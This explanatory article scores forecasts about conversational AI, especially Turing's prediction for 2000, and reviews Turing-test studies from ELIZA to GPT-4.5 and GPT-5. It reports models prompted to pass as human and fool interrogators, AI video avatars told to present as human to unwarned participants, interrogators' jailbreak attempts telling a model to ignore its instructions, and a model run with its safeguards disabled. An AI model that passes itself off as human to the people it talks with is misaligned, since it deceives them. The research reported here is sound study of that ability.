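# How well calibrated were predictions about conversational AI?

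## What is a conversational milestone, and how is a forecast of one scored?

Conversational AI is software that exchanges language with people, in writing or speech. Forecasts about it go back at least to 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted how well a computer would pass for a person in typed conversation about fifty years later. Computer scientists, inventors, sceptics, survey respondents and bettors have since added their own dates and odds. Many of those dates have passed, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened.

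The comparison matters for forecasts that have not yet come due. Officials and companies use predictions about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, when they make decisions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Until forecasts come due, nobody can tell how far to trust their probabilities. Forecasts about conversation have a longer record than those about most other parts of AI.

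A conversational milestone is a stated level of machine performance in dialogue or language that a forecast can be checked against. "Computers will understand us" is too vague to count. "A computer will handle a bank's phone calls as well as its human staff" comes much closer, though someone still has to decide what "as well as" means.

### The imitation game

The best-known milestone comes from a guessing game for three people in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another, and they communicate by teleprinter to hide their voices. The interrogator asks questions to work out which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.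 The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a reprint of the paper, points out that the man-woman game is part of the scoring, because its error rate is the standard the machine has to match.

Most researchers have since settled on a simpler version of the imitation game, or Turing test, in which a human interrogator, communicating by text, tries to tell a machine from a person. In a three-party test, the interrogator talks with one machine and one person and must say which is which. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks with one partner and must say whether it is human.

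The two formats need different measures. The three-party test is usually scored by win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. Chance would give 50%, so if a machine reaches 50%, the interrogators could not tell it from a person. But bored interrogators who guess at random would produce the same figure. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) guarded against this by also testing ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. If interrogators reliably spot ELIZA, inattention is unlikely to explain a 50% win rate for a newer system.

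A two-party test has no such natural pass mark. In Jones and Bergen (2024), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, interrogators talked with one partner for five minutes. They judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22%, and the real humans only 67%. GPT-4 passed if passing means convincing at least half of the interrogators, but it fell 13 points short if passing means being judged human as often as the real people were. A forecast that named a year for "passing the Turing test" would be right or wrong on the same data, depending on which definition was used.

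The three-party test is probably harder for the machine than the two-party test. The interrogator can compare the machine with an actual person and knows that exactly one of the two is human. In a two-party test, the interrogator has only a mental picture of how people talk, and can start calling everyone human. Jones and Bergen cite earlier three-party tests in which interrogators correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

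Turing specified few other details. He mentioned five minutes of questioning and an "average interrogator", and his forecast required only that such an interrogator be wrong at least 30% of the time. He did not say whether experts could take part, how much the players should know about one another, or what they should stand to gain. Each of these choices can change when a machine passes.

### Other milestones

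Forecasters have also put dates on skills more useful than passing for human. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a 2016 survey that asked machine learning researchers about dozens of tasks, several of them in language. One was answering a bank's telephones as well as human staff, which requires speech recognition and patience with customers but not pretending to be a person. Another was translating as well as bilingual humans, which requires no dialogue. The researchers also gave dates for answering factual questions, where an answer is right or wrong, and open-ended questions, where someone has to judge whether the answer is good.

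Another aim is to hold a partner's interest, which Amazon made the goal of the Alexa Prize, a university competition for "socialbots" that chat with people through its Alexa devices. The target is unusually checkable for such a subjective quality. According to Amazon's *Five Alexa Prize finalists announced*, to meet the main challenge a team must earn a composite score, a type of average, of at least 4.0 out of 5 from the judges, who must also find that at least two-thirds of its conversations in the final stay coherent and engaging for 20 minutes.

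Success at one milestone can even make another harder to reach. Jones and Bergen sorted the reasons that interrogators gave for their verdicts, and some of the most accurate were about ignorance, since a partner who did not know something was more likely to be the person. A machine that answers factual questions better than experts would have to hide that ability to win the imitation game. So a forecast about one kind of milestone should be scored only on what happened with that kind.

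### Calibration and its neighbours

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. In an early check from weather forecasting, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau sorted 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, 1950). It rained half the time when the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, and 7% of the time when the forecaster had put it below 20%. The forecaster could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but the high probabilities were much too high.

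Accuracy is how close a forecast comes to what happened, and good calibration doesn't guarantee it. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day.

Overconfidence is easy to confuse with timing bias. Overconfidence means giving probabilities too close to 0 or 1, or date ranges too narrow, for the outcomes that follow. Timing bias means giving dates that tend to be too early or too late. A forecaster can have one fault without the other, as two hypothetical forecasters show. Each gives ten milestones a median date of 2020, meaning an even chance by that year, and adds a range of years that should contain the outcome with 80% probability.

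Anna's range is 2018 to 2022. Five of her milestones arrive in 2014 and five in 2026. Her errors cancel out, so she has no timing bias, but she is badly overconfident because none of the outcomes falls inside her range. Ben's range is 2010 to 2040. Eight of his milestones arrive between 2025 and 2035 and two in 2045. His range contains eight of the ten outcomes, as it should, but all his median dates are too early. Strictly speaking, Ben is miscalibrated too, since half of his milestones should have arrived by 2020. A wider range would not fix this, because he centred his forecast too early.

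### The Brier score

For events that either happen or do not, the usual measure is the score that Brier proposed in the same paper. In its modern form it is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and the score runs from 0 to 1. (Brier's original version also counted the probability of the event not happening, so its values are twice as large.)

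Take ten milestones, of which six happen. A forecaster who says 90% every time has a squared gap of 0.01 for each of the six and 0.81 for each of the four that fail:

(6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33

Someone who says 60% every time does better:

(6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24

The bolder forecaster was nearly right six times but still got the worse score, because squaring penalizes confident misses heavily. Brier showed that a forecaster who always gives the same probability scores best when it equals the frequency of the event. If a share f of the events happens and the forecaster always says p, the score is (p − f)² + f(1 − f). The second term is 0.24 here whatever the forecaster says. The first term measures miscalibration, and it is 0 for a forecast of 60% and 0.09 for a forecast of 90%.

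By the same algebra, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, such as 60% if they think the chance is 60%.

Scoring below 0.24 requires some ability to judge which milestones are more likely to happen. Suppose a third forecaster says 80% for five of the ten, of which four happen, and 40% for the other five, of which two happen. This forecaster is as well calibrated as the one who always says 60%, but scores 0.20.

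Metaculus, a website that collects and combines probability forecasts from its users, gives two reference points. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average, which is no worse than the 90% forecaster's score. A skilled forecaster can also score near 0.25, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will score about that on a question that is close to a coin toss. Brier scores therefore compare forecasters fairly only when they have answered the same questions.

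### Scoring dates

Many forecasts about AI give a date instead of a probability. The simplest way to score them is by the error in years, which is the outcome date minus the median forecast date. The average signed error measures timing bias, and it is positive when the forecasts were too early on average. The average absolute error measures how far off the forecaster usually was. Anna's average signed error is zero, and her average absolute error is six years.

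The other check is how often the outcome falls inside the forecast range. The 2016 survey asked how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The period between the 10% and 90% dates is an 80% range. For telephone banking, the median answers were three, six and ten years, or 2019, 2022 and 2026. If the forecasts are well calibrated, then over many tasks about eight outcomes in ten should fall inside their ranges, with about one in ten earlier and one in ten later.

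Forecasters can get good coverage by giving very wide ranges, since a range of two centuries will include nearly everything. Metaculus addresses this with the continuous ranked probability score. A full forecast of a date implies a probability that the event will have happened by 2025, another for 2026, and so on, and the score is the average of the Brier scores of all those implied forecasts. Ranges that are too wide or in the wrong place score badly.

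A forecaster's errors can also cancel out across subjects. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked at where the true values fell within the range forecasters had thought possible. He found no sign of bias over all 69 resolved questions, but the forecasters had expected too little progress on standard tests of AI performance and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. When a forecast was too optimistic, the true value was more likely to lie below the forecast's 10% point than between its 10% and 50% points. If the forecasts had been calibrated, the true value would have been four times as likely to lie between those two points as below the 10% point.

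### Limits on any verdict

These methods need probabilities, or at least ranges, and much of the older record has neither. For a single claim that machines will converse by the year 2000, we can measure how many years early or late it was, but not its calibration, because the speaker may have meant an even chance or near certainty. Even a stated probability would not help much in a single case, since a calibrated forecaster who says 80% is wrong one time in five.

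Leaving out open questions can also bias the score, though less obviously. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten milestones a median date of 2030, perhaps three will have happened by 2026. All three came before the median, so a scorer who counts only those will find the forecaster too pessimistic every time. The later milestones that would offset them have no date yet. Questions of the form "will it happen by 2030?" have a similar problem, because they can resolve yes at any time but usually can't resolve no until the deadline. Scorers can avoid this bias by including the open questions and comparing how many milestones were expected by now with how many have happened. Patrick Levermore of the research group Rethink Priorities did this for 32 tasks from the 2016 survey. Levermore (2023) estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 to be feasible by then, and judged that 10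 were.

That figure of 10 was a judgement, and Levermore's own 90% range for it ran from 7 to 15. The researchers would look slightly too optimistic if the true figure were 7 and far too pessimistic if it were 15. Much of the uncertainty arises because the survey defined a "feasible" task as one that one of the best-resourced labs could implement in under a year if it chose, and outsiders cannot see what a lab could do. Forecasting platforms try to reduce the scorer's discretion by publishing resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether an event has happened, but most forecasts made before such platforms existed had none.

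The number of forecasts also overstates the evidence. Large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, settled many questions within a few years. Levermore's list of tasks achieved by February 2023 includes answering factual questions, answering open-ended ones and writing good Python code, all of which such models do. Forecasts of these tasks therefore largely test whether researchers foresaw a single method. In the extreme case, if ten milestones depend wholly on one breakthrough with a 60% chance, a calibrated forecaster gives each a 60% chance. Either all ten then happen, for a Brier score of 0.16, or none do, for a score of 0.36, and either result is little evidence about the forecaster.

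If the outcomes of n forecasts have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information on the overall success rate as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent outcomes. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Luck matters even when outcomes are uncorrelated. Metaculus simulated 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, treating every outcome as independent, and a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than the real one nearly a quarter of the time.

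## When did machines start to pass as human in conversation?

Machines first passed a controlled three-party test in 2025. Interrogators had up to five minutes to question a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 by text, and they picked GPT-4.5 as the human in nearly three-quarters of the games. Chatbots had fooled some people for decades before that, mostly when the judges had to keep to one topic or the program played a character people expected little from. When the tests were spoken rather than typed, in 2025 and early 2026, most people recognised the machine.

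### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in what the user typed and turning statements into questions. If a user typed "I am unhappy", it might ask how long they had been unhappy. Some users confided in it, which troubled Weizenbaum. He did not run an imitation game with ELIZA, and its scores come from much later researchers who used it as a control.

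Regular contests began in 1991 with the Loebner Prize, funded by the businessman Hugh Loebner. Judges held text conversations with machines and people and tried to guess which was which (Biever, 2023, *The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail*). At the first contest, in Boston, each terminal covered one topic and the judges were members of the public. Five of the ten judges mistook the winning program, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, for a person. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so almost any odd reply could fit. Three judges also mistook a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a computer.

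Fooling five of ten judges was the best result of the decade, but it is weak evidence about open conversation because the contest limited topics at the time. The organisers dropped those limits in 1995, and no winner from then to 2000 came close to fooling half of the judges. The contest gave an award each year to the most humanlike program, however few judges it fooled. Nobody won Loebner's larger prizes, which were for a program that judges could not tell from a person. According to Biever, the contests stopped after 2019 because Loebner had died and the money had run out.

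In 2008, a program called Elbot came close to the 30% error rate in Turing's forecast. In five-minute conversations at the University of Reading, it convinced three of twelve judges (25%) that it was human. One more judge would have raised the rate to 33%.

In June 2014, at an event organised by the University of Reading at the Royal Society in London, ten of 30 judges (33%) took the chatbot Eugene Goostman for a human after five minutes of conversation. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa writing in his second language, so judges could attribute its ignorance to his age and its clumsy sentences to his limited English. The organisers announced that a machine had passed the Turing test, a claim that depends on treating 30% as the pass mark. Even by that standard the result was uncertain, because with only 30 judges the 95% confidence interval around 33% runs from about 19% to 51%.

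At a 2011 festival in Guwahati, India, people who took part in or watched four-minute typed conversations judged the chatbot Cleverbot human 59% of the time and judged real people human 63% of the time. Spectators could not ask follow-up questions, so these votes are not comparable with the verdicts of interrogators who can.

### Two-party tests of language models

Large language models changed the results of two-party tests first. Jones and Bergen report that GPT-4 scored 54% in 2024 and that OpenAI's next model, GPT-4o, later reached 77% in the same kind of test. In both cases the researchers used a persona prompt, an instruction to play a particular kind of person.

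A two-party score depends partly on how suspicious people already are, and many have become very suspicious. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with online group discussions, some of which included an AI participant. Afterwards, 61% of people in the groups without an AI believed that someone in their discussion had been one, compared with at most 66% in the groups that did include one. In such conditions, a machine's score can be raised by people guessing or lowered by their accusing everyone.

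In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people played a cooperative game with a partner by exchanging short descriptions. When the partner was OpenAI's GPT-5 in its default form, 12% believed it was human. When the researchers told the model to use analogies and keep its descriptions very short, 59% did. When the partner was a real person, 84% did. With these instructions, GPT-5 convinced more than half of its partners but still fell 25 points short of a person. The sample was small, with 39 sessions for each version of the model, but the gap was too large to attribute to chance.

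### GPT-4.5 and Llama in the three-party test

Jones and Bergen released results from their three-party test in March 2025 and published an expanded version in the journal *PNAS* in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness.

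The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and sent the first message in each. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the machines waited before replying so that their speed would not give them away. After five minutes, or sooner if they wished, the interrogator said which partner they thought was human, how sure they were and why. The median conversation had eight messages, about four from each side.

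Two of the machines, GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, played with and without a persona. The persona prompt described an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The plainer prompt said that the model was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. Both prompts also supplied facts that the human players would know, such as recent news and how much the study paid. The researchers chose these models and this persona after trying seven models and five prompts. The main games were played afresh after that choice, so it did not inflate the win rates, but the rates show what models can do when someone has looked for a good set-up.

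ELIZA and GPT-4o, the latter without the persona, served as baselines. Across 1,023 games, the win rates were as follows:

| Machine | Persona prompt? | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 18% | 27% | 23% |
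| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if interrogators were not significantly better than chance at picking the person. That rule is lenient on its own, because a small or careless study will also fail to find a difference. ELIZA's low scores rule out general carelessness, and GPT-4.5 with the persona would have passed a stricter test, since it won significantly more than half of its games in both groups. The evidence for Llama is weaker, because its win rate was above chance among the online workers but slightly below 50% among the students.

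The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, even though it had been told that it was playing the imitation game. It could evidently produce humanlike conversation but needed a prompt describing what that would look like. For the same reason, GPT-4o's 21% win rate is a poor guide to what it could do. GPT-4o never played a three-party game with the persona, and it had done very well with a persona in the two-party test.

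A machine could seem more human than a real person because the interrogators were comparing each partner with their own idea of how people and chatbots write, and many real people don't write the way the interrogators expected people to. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

### What interrogators asked

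Turing imagined an interrogator asking for a sonnet, an addition sum and a chess move. Most real interrogators made small talk. They asked about things like the witness's day or job in 61% of games, and explored opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50% (a game could fall into several categories). They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19% of games, and asked knowledge or reasoning questions in only 12%.

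Interrogators were right most often when they typed something bizarre, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, such as an order to ignore all earlier ones. Few did either, and those who did may simply have been better interrogators. Questions about the weather or human experience were among the least useful. Models learn from huge amounts of writing about these topics, so it may be easy for them to give humanlike answers.

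Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing linguistic style (27%), such as a typo or casual phrase, and then the flow of the interaction (23%), such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Many could give only a gut feeling. Some chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. Reasons about how directly a witness handled questions were among the most accurate.

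The students did better than the online workers with every approach but one. They asked more logic and maths questions, while the workers asked more about emotions and tried more often to get witnesses to say something taboo. Students also had the advantage of being able to ask about campus life and current slang. They still judged GPT-4.5 to be the human, over their fellow students, 69% of the time. Knowing a lot about language models or using chatbots often did not reliably make participants more accurate.

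### Fifteen minutes instead of five

To address the objection that four replies are too few, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games with 205 online workers. Every conversation lasted the full fifteen minutes, and the median length was 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%.

Both language models passed again, even though the games were three times as long. The extra time may still have helped interrogators. Llama and ELIZA played both versions against online workers, and in the longer one Llama fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA from 27% to 17%. Either fall could be due to chance or to having different participants, but both were in the same direction. Within the fifteen-minute games, however, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Whether an hour would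 be enough to expose a good model is unknown.

### Why did Temtsin and colleagues find the opposite?

Temtsin and colleagues (2025) argued that the studies reporting a pass had not faithfully followed Turing's instructions. They ran a three-party game with GPT-4 Turbo and no time limit, and ran Turing's man-woman game as the benchmark he had described. All but one participant correctly identified the machine.

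The two studies used different models, prompts, time limits and participants, which could explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Much of the gap also appears within Jones and Bergen's own results. Removing the persona from GPT-4.5 lowered its win rate by 37 percentage points. Switching to GPT-4o, also without a persona, lowered it by another 15, to 21% overall and 17% against students. GPT-4o was the successor to GPT-4 Turbo and the closest model to it that they tested. From 21%, a modest further drop would mean that nearly everyone spotted the machine.

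Of these differences, researchers have measured the effect of the prompt most cleanly, because they tested GPT-4.5 and Llama with and without the persona under the same rules. The effect of the model is harder to isolate. GPT-4o was tested without the persona that helped the others most, so nobody knows how it would have compared with GPT-4.5 if both had used it.

Time probably contributed as well. An interrogator without a deadline can keep asking questions until something reveals the machine, which should hurt a weaker model most. But removing the deadline does not guarantee detection. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a test in Finland in which 36 people played a three-party game in Finnish against ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026. The games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 participants were right, 16 were wrong and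 three were undecided.

The researchers had expected the judges to win because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written standard. Yet judges who relied on language, especially colloquial words, were wrong more often than right. Judges who looked for signs of a personal history and tastes, or who probed for the known weaknesses of language models, did somewhat better.

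In this test, Segersven and Henttonen gave the model the same description of the game that the participants received and asked it to write its own prompt, adding only that each answer should be about as long as the human's. A newer model could thus do for itself some of what GPT-4.5 had failed to do with the plain prompt. This is also relevant to the objection that models pass only because researchers write clever personas for them.

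We should treat this result with some caution. Although the sessions were long, the median judge asked only five questions, because each participant also had to answer someone else's questions and give a verdict with reasons after every exchange. The number of replies judges saw was therefore closer to that in the five-minute test than in the fifteen-minute one. The sample was also small, and if we leave out the three undecided judges, the figures are compatible with a true accuracy from about 35% to 67%. The test also had no weak chatbot like ELIZA to check that the judges could catch an easy target.

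Win rates with students and online workers differed by 6 percentage points for GPT-4.5 with the persona and by 19 for Llama, calculated from the unrounded rates. These differences are large enough to turn a pass into a narrow failure, but not to explain why almost nobody was fooled. Specialist judges might make a larger difference. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

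The man-woman benchmark can't explain the disagreement, because it changes how many errors count as a pass, and one error would be a failure under nearly any standard. Temtsin and colleagues showed that GPT-4 Turbo, as they set it up, was easy to recognise as a machine. That result is consistent with GPT-4.5's later success, but it doesn't show how GPT-4.5 or a newer model would do under their rules.

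### Reading a conversation and taking part in one

A much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. It reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, but only one of the six tasks tested was conversation. The others included captioning images, naming the main colour of a picture and predicting where people look. The study's September 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, sets out the details.

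For the conversation task, the researchers collected 510 typed conversations between two people, two machines or one of each, most with twelve entries from each side. Separate judges then read them and decided who was human. They judged people to be human 66% of the time and machines to be human 53% of the time.

Some of the most convincing models were old. Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot passed for human 67% of the time when talking to another AI, more often than people did when talking to each other (64%). When BlenderBot talked to a person, the figure dropped to 49%. Human judges found BlenderBot the hardest of the models to detect, but it was the easiest to detect with a simple statistical classifier applied to single sentences. People can therefore mistake a machine for a human even when its text contains obvious signs that they aren't looking for.

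Zhang and colleagues then let the judges ask the questions. In a phone app, a judge questioned one person and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from before GPT-4, for up to 20 exchanges. The judges told the two apart every time, even when the human players tried to imitate a machine. The researchers say the model was recognizable because it sometimes refused a question by saying it was an AI, had trouble expressing feelings, and gave replies that differed in length and timing from those of people typing on phones.

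They repeated the live test using Llama 3 70B, a Meta model, with its safeguards disabled, to find out how much the refusals explained the judges' perfect accuracy. The 28 judges were no longer perfect over 188 trials, but they did better when they had more exchanges, which supports the view that more time helps judges identify a middling model.

The 72,191 tests are mostly a different kind of evidence from Jones and Bergen's 1,023 games, because nearly all of them had people judge fixed material. The live tests used older models, and their results agree reasonably well with the rest of the record: interrogators always caught a model from before GPT-4 and sometimes missed a later one. In the larger study, a group of 33 AI experts recognised machine-made answers more often than other judges did, whereas self-reported knowledge of language models made no consistent difference in Jones and Bergen's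 games.

### Spoken conversation

Speech gives people more clues than text does, and so far machines have been much worse at passing as human in it. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine voice systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Volunteers talked with them in a recording studio, typically for 20 to 60 seconds. Nearly 400 people then listened to recordings in English or Chinese and said whether the second speaker was a person or a machine, making 2,968 judgements by mid-September 2025.

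Listeners took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system. They recognised real people 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The researchers had even made the test easier for the machines by evening out the pauses, leaving out many human conversations with interruptions, and removing recordings in which a system said it was a machine.

Raters rarely faulted what the machines said, scoring them close to people on logic and on remembering earlier parts of the conversation. The machines lost points on emotion and personality, and because their rhythm was too regular, their stress was weak or misplaced, and they lacked "um"s and audible breaths. Conversations that the researchers scripted and generated with speech software were judged human more often than most of the live systems, but less often than real people. A better artificial voice would therefore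 close only part of the gap.

The other controlled study used video as well as sound. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) put 200 people on video calls with AI avatars without warning them that their partner was an AI. The avatars had instructions to present themselves as human. Afterwards, 80.5% of the participants said they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI, and 1% said they never had.

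These figures may exaggerate how obvious the avatars were. The researchers revealed the answer by asking participants how long it had taken them to realise they were talking to an AI, and people who had not been sure may have been reluctant to admit it. The study also had no calls with real people for comparison. However, the avatars' slow replies were a serious handicap. They took 3.8 seconds on average to reply, compared with about a quarter of a second between English speakers face to face. Participants also mentioned unnatural movement and facial expressions. They rated the sound as more realistic than the picture, so a voice on its own might have gone undetected for longer.

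The calls totaled 37 hours, or about 11 minutes each. So spoken tests have reached ten minutes, but only with a visible avatar and no human control group. No test of live, voice-only conversation of that length was found. Both studies used systems that companies have since replaced. Their results describe 2025 and the first half of 2026, and later voice systems may do better.

### Conditions met and not yet tested

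The table gives the first date for each condition in the tests above. If a study did not report when its sessions took place, the table uses the date the study was first released. "None found" means that no controlled test of a language model under that condition was found, not that a model failed one.

| Condition | First met | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text, one fixed topic, half of the judges convinced | 1991 | PC Therapist convinced 5 of 10 |
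| Text, five minutes, at least 30% of judges convinced | June 2014 | Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 |
| Two-party text, five minutes, judged human at least half of the time | 2024 | GPT-4: 54%; real people: 67% |
| Three-party text, five minutes, win rate of at least 50% | March 2025 | GPT-4.5: 73%; Llama 3.1: 56%; both with a persona |
| The same without a persona | Not met | GPT-4.5: 36%; Llama 3.1: 38% |
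| Three-party text, fifteen minutes | May 2026 | GPT-5: 59%; Llama 3.1: 56%; both with a persona |
| Three-party text in Finnish, no time limit, prompt written by the model | May 2026 | ChatGPT 5.2: 17 judges right, 16 wrong, 3 undecided |
| Recorded speech, usually under a minute | Not met | Nine systems: 7% to 31% |
| Live video call, about 11 minutes | Not met | 80.5% of participants said they noticed within ten seconds |
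| Live voice-only conversation, ten minutes or more | None found | |
| Three-party text with AI experts or well-paid interrogators, current models | None found | |
| An hour or more of continuous questioning by text (a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two hours) | None found | |

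## How accurate was Turing's forecast for the year 2000?

Turing's forecast was about 25 years too early if we count to March 2025, when a machine first met his terms in a controlled three-party test. On a looser reading of those terms, it was 14 years too early. In the 1950 paper that introduced the imitation game, Turing wrote that he believed programmers would be able, in about fifty years, to make a computer with a store of about a billion binary digits play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

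In the same paragraph, Turing predicted that people would come to talk about machines differently. On the radio in 1952, he predicted that success at what may have been a harder version of the game would take much longer.

### A forecast about error rates

Turing's 70% is an upper limit on the interrogator's success rate. Guessing would give 50%, so a machine could meet the forecast even if interrogators identified it correctly more than twice as often as they failed to. Some commentators have misread the figure as a prediction that computers would fool the interrogator 70% of the time. Jack Copeland corrects them in his introduction to *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing, Braithwaite and colleagues, 1952), the transcript of the radio discussion.

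The 70% figure was a forecast, not a definition of intelligence. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a comparison with the man-woman game, which has no fixed percentage. He gave the 70% several pages later, when he set out his own expectations. He also allowed that a machine might do something worth calling thinking, but so differently from a person that it would lose the game. On the radio he said outright that he did not want to define thinking. If the forecast failed, then, it failed as an estimate of progress in programming, and the failure is not evidence about whether machines think.

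### Where the 10⁹ and the fifty years came from

Turing measured a computer's storage in binary digits, or bits, by taking the base-two logarithm of the number of states it could be in. The computer at Manchester, where he worked, held about 165,000 bits.

Turing based his estimate of the storage the game would need on the capacity of the brain. Estimates of that capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and he favored the low end. He thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of it, and that most of the rest probably held visual impressions. He would therefore be surprised if the game took more than 10⁹ bits, "at any rate against a blind man", presumably because a machine playing against a sighted person might need visual memories too. He put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits.

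The estimate of labour follows from the storage figure. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that pace every day for fifty years would produce

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹

digits, enough to fill the store if they never had to throw any work away.

Turing assumed the fifty-year period in this calculation rather than deriving it. Six hundred people could have filled the same store in five years. The calculation shows that the job was not absurdly large, but Turing gave no argument for why it should take until 2000 rather than 1970 or 2050. He thought that computers were probably already fast enough and that the problem was mainly programming.

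Turing was right that computers would have this much storage by 2000. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, and ordinary home computers had larger hard disks well before then. It is less clear that a billion bits is enough to play the game well. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the two models that passed in 2025, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, some 6,500 times Turing's figure. Even compressed to four bits each, they would take up about 1,600 times his figure. Measured in powers of ten, the uncompressed total is near the middle of the range he quoted for the brain, so he went wrong partly by favouring the low end. A much smaller program might do the same job, but none has done so in the three-party tests described above.

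Turing was less accurate about speed. A model of that size does roughly 800 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it writes. At a thousand operations a second, a generous figure for the Manchester computer, writing a single word or part of a word would take about 25 years.

Turing's guess about how the program would be made has proved more accurate than his figures. He wanted a faster method than having sixty people write it by hand, so he suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside. Developers of large language models also rely on training, and they have a limited understanding of what goes on inside the models.

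### The test results in Turing's terms

At the end of the century, the closest thing to Turing's experiment was the Loebner Prize contest. At the January 2000 contest at Dartmouth College, judges mistook people for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a person, according to Copeland's introduction to the Turing and colleagues transcript. The judges met one partner at a time, and Copeland thinks this format works against the machine, because judges who are determined not to be fooled can call everyone a computer. A small contest also cannot show what the best programmers could have built. The result is still good evidence that the forecast was wrong, since a machine that met it should have fooled about three judges in ten.

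To compare later tests with the forecast, we have to convert win rates into rates of correct identification. In a three-party game, the two rates add up to 100%. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) first reported GPT-4.5's win rate of 73%, which means that interrogators were right 27% of the time. The table converts all the results from the paper's five-minute games. The forecast holds wherever interrogators were right 70% of the time or less.

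| Machine | Students right | Online workers right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 55% | 35% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 74% | 53% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 72% | 58% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 82% | 73% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 83% | 75% | 79% |

Turing's forecast allowed interrogators to be right up to 70% of the time, so GPT-4.5 and Llama met it overall even without a persona, when neither came close to a 50% win rate. The meaning of "average interrogator" matters in that case, because the students alone slightly exceeded the limit. It hardly matters with the persona, because both groups of interrogators were far below 70% against GPT-4.5, though neither was a random sample of the public. Interrogators also stayed under the limit when they had more time, since GPT-5 won 59% of the fifteen-minute games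 and they were therefore right 41% of the time.

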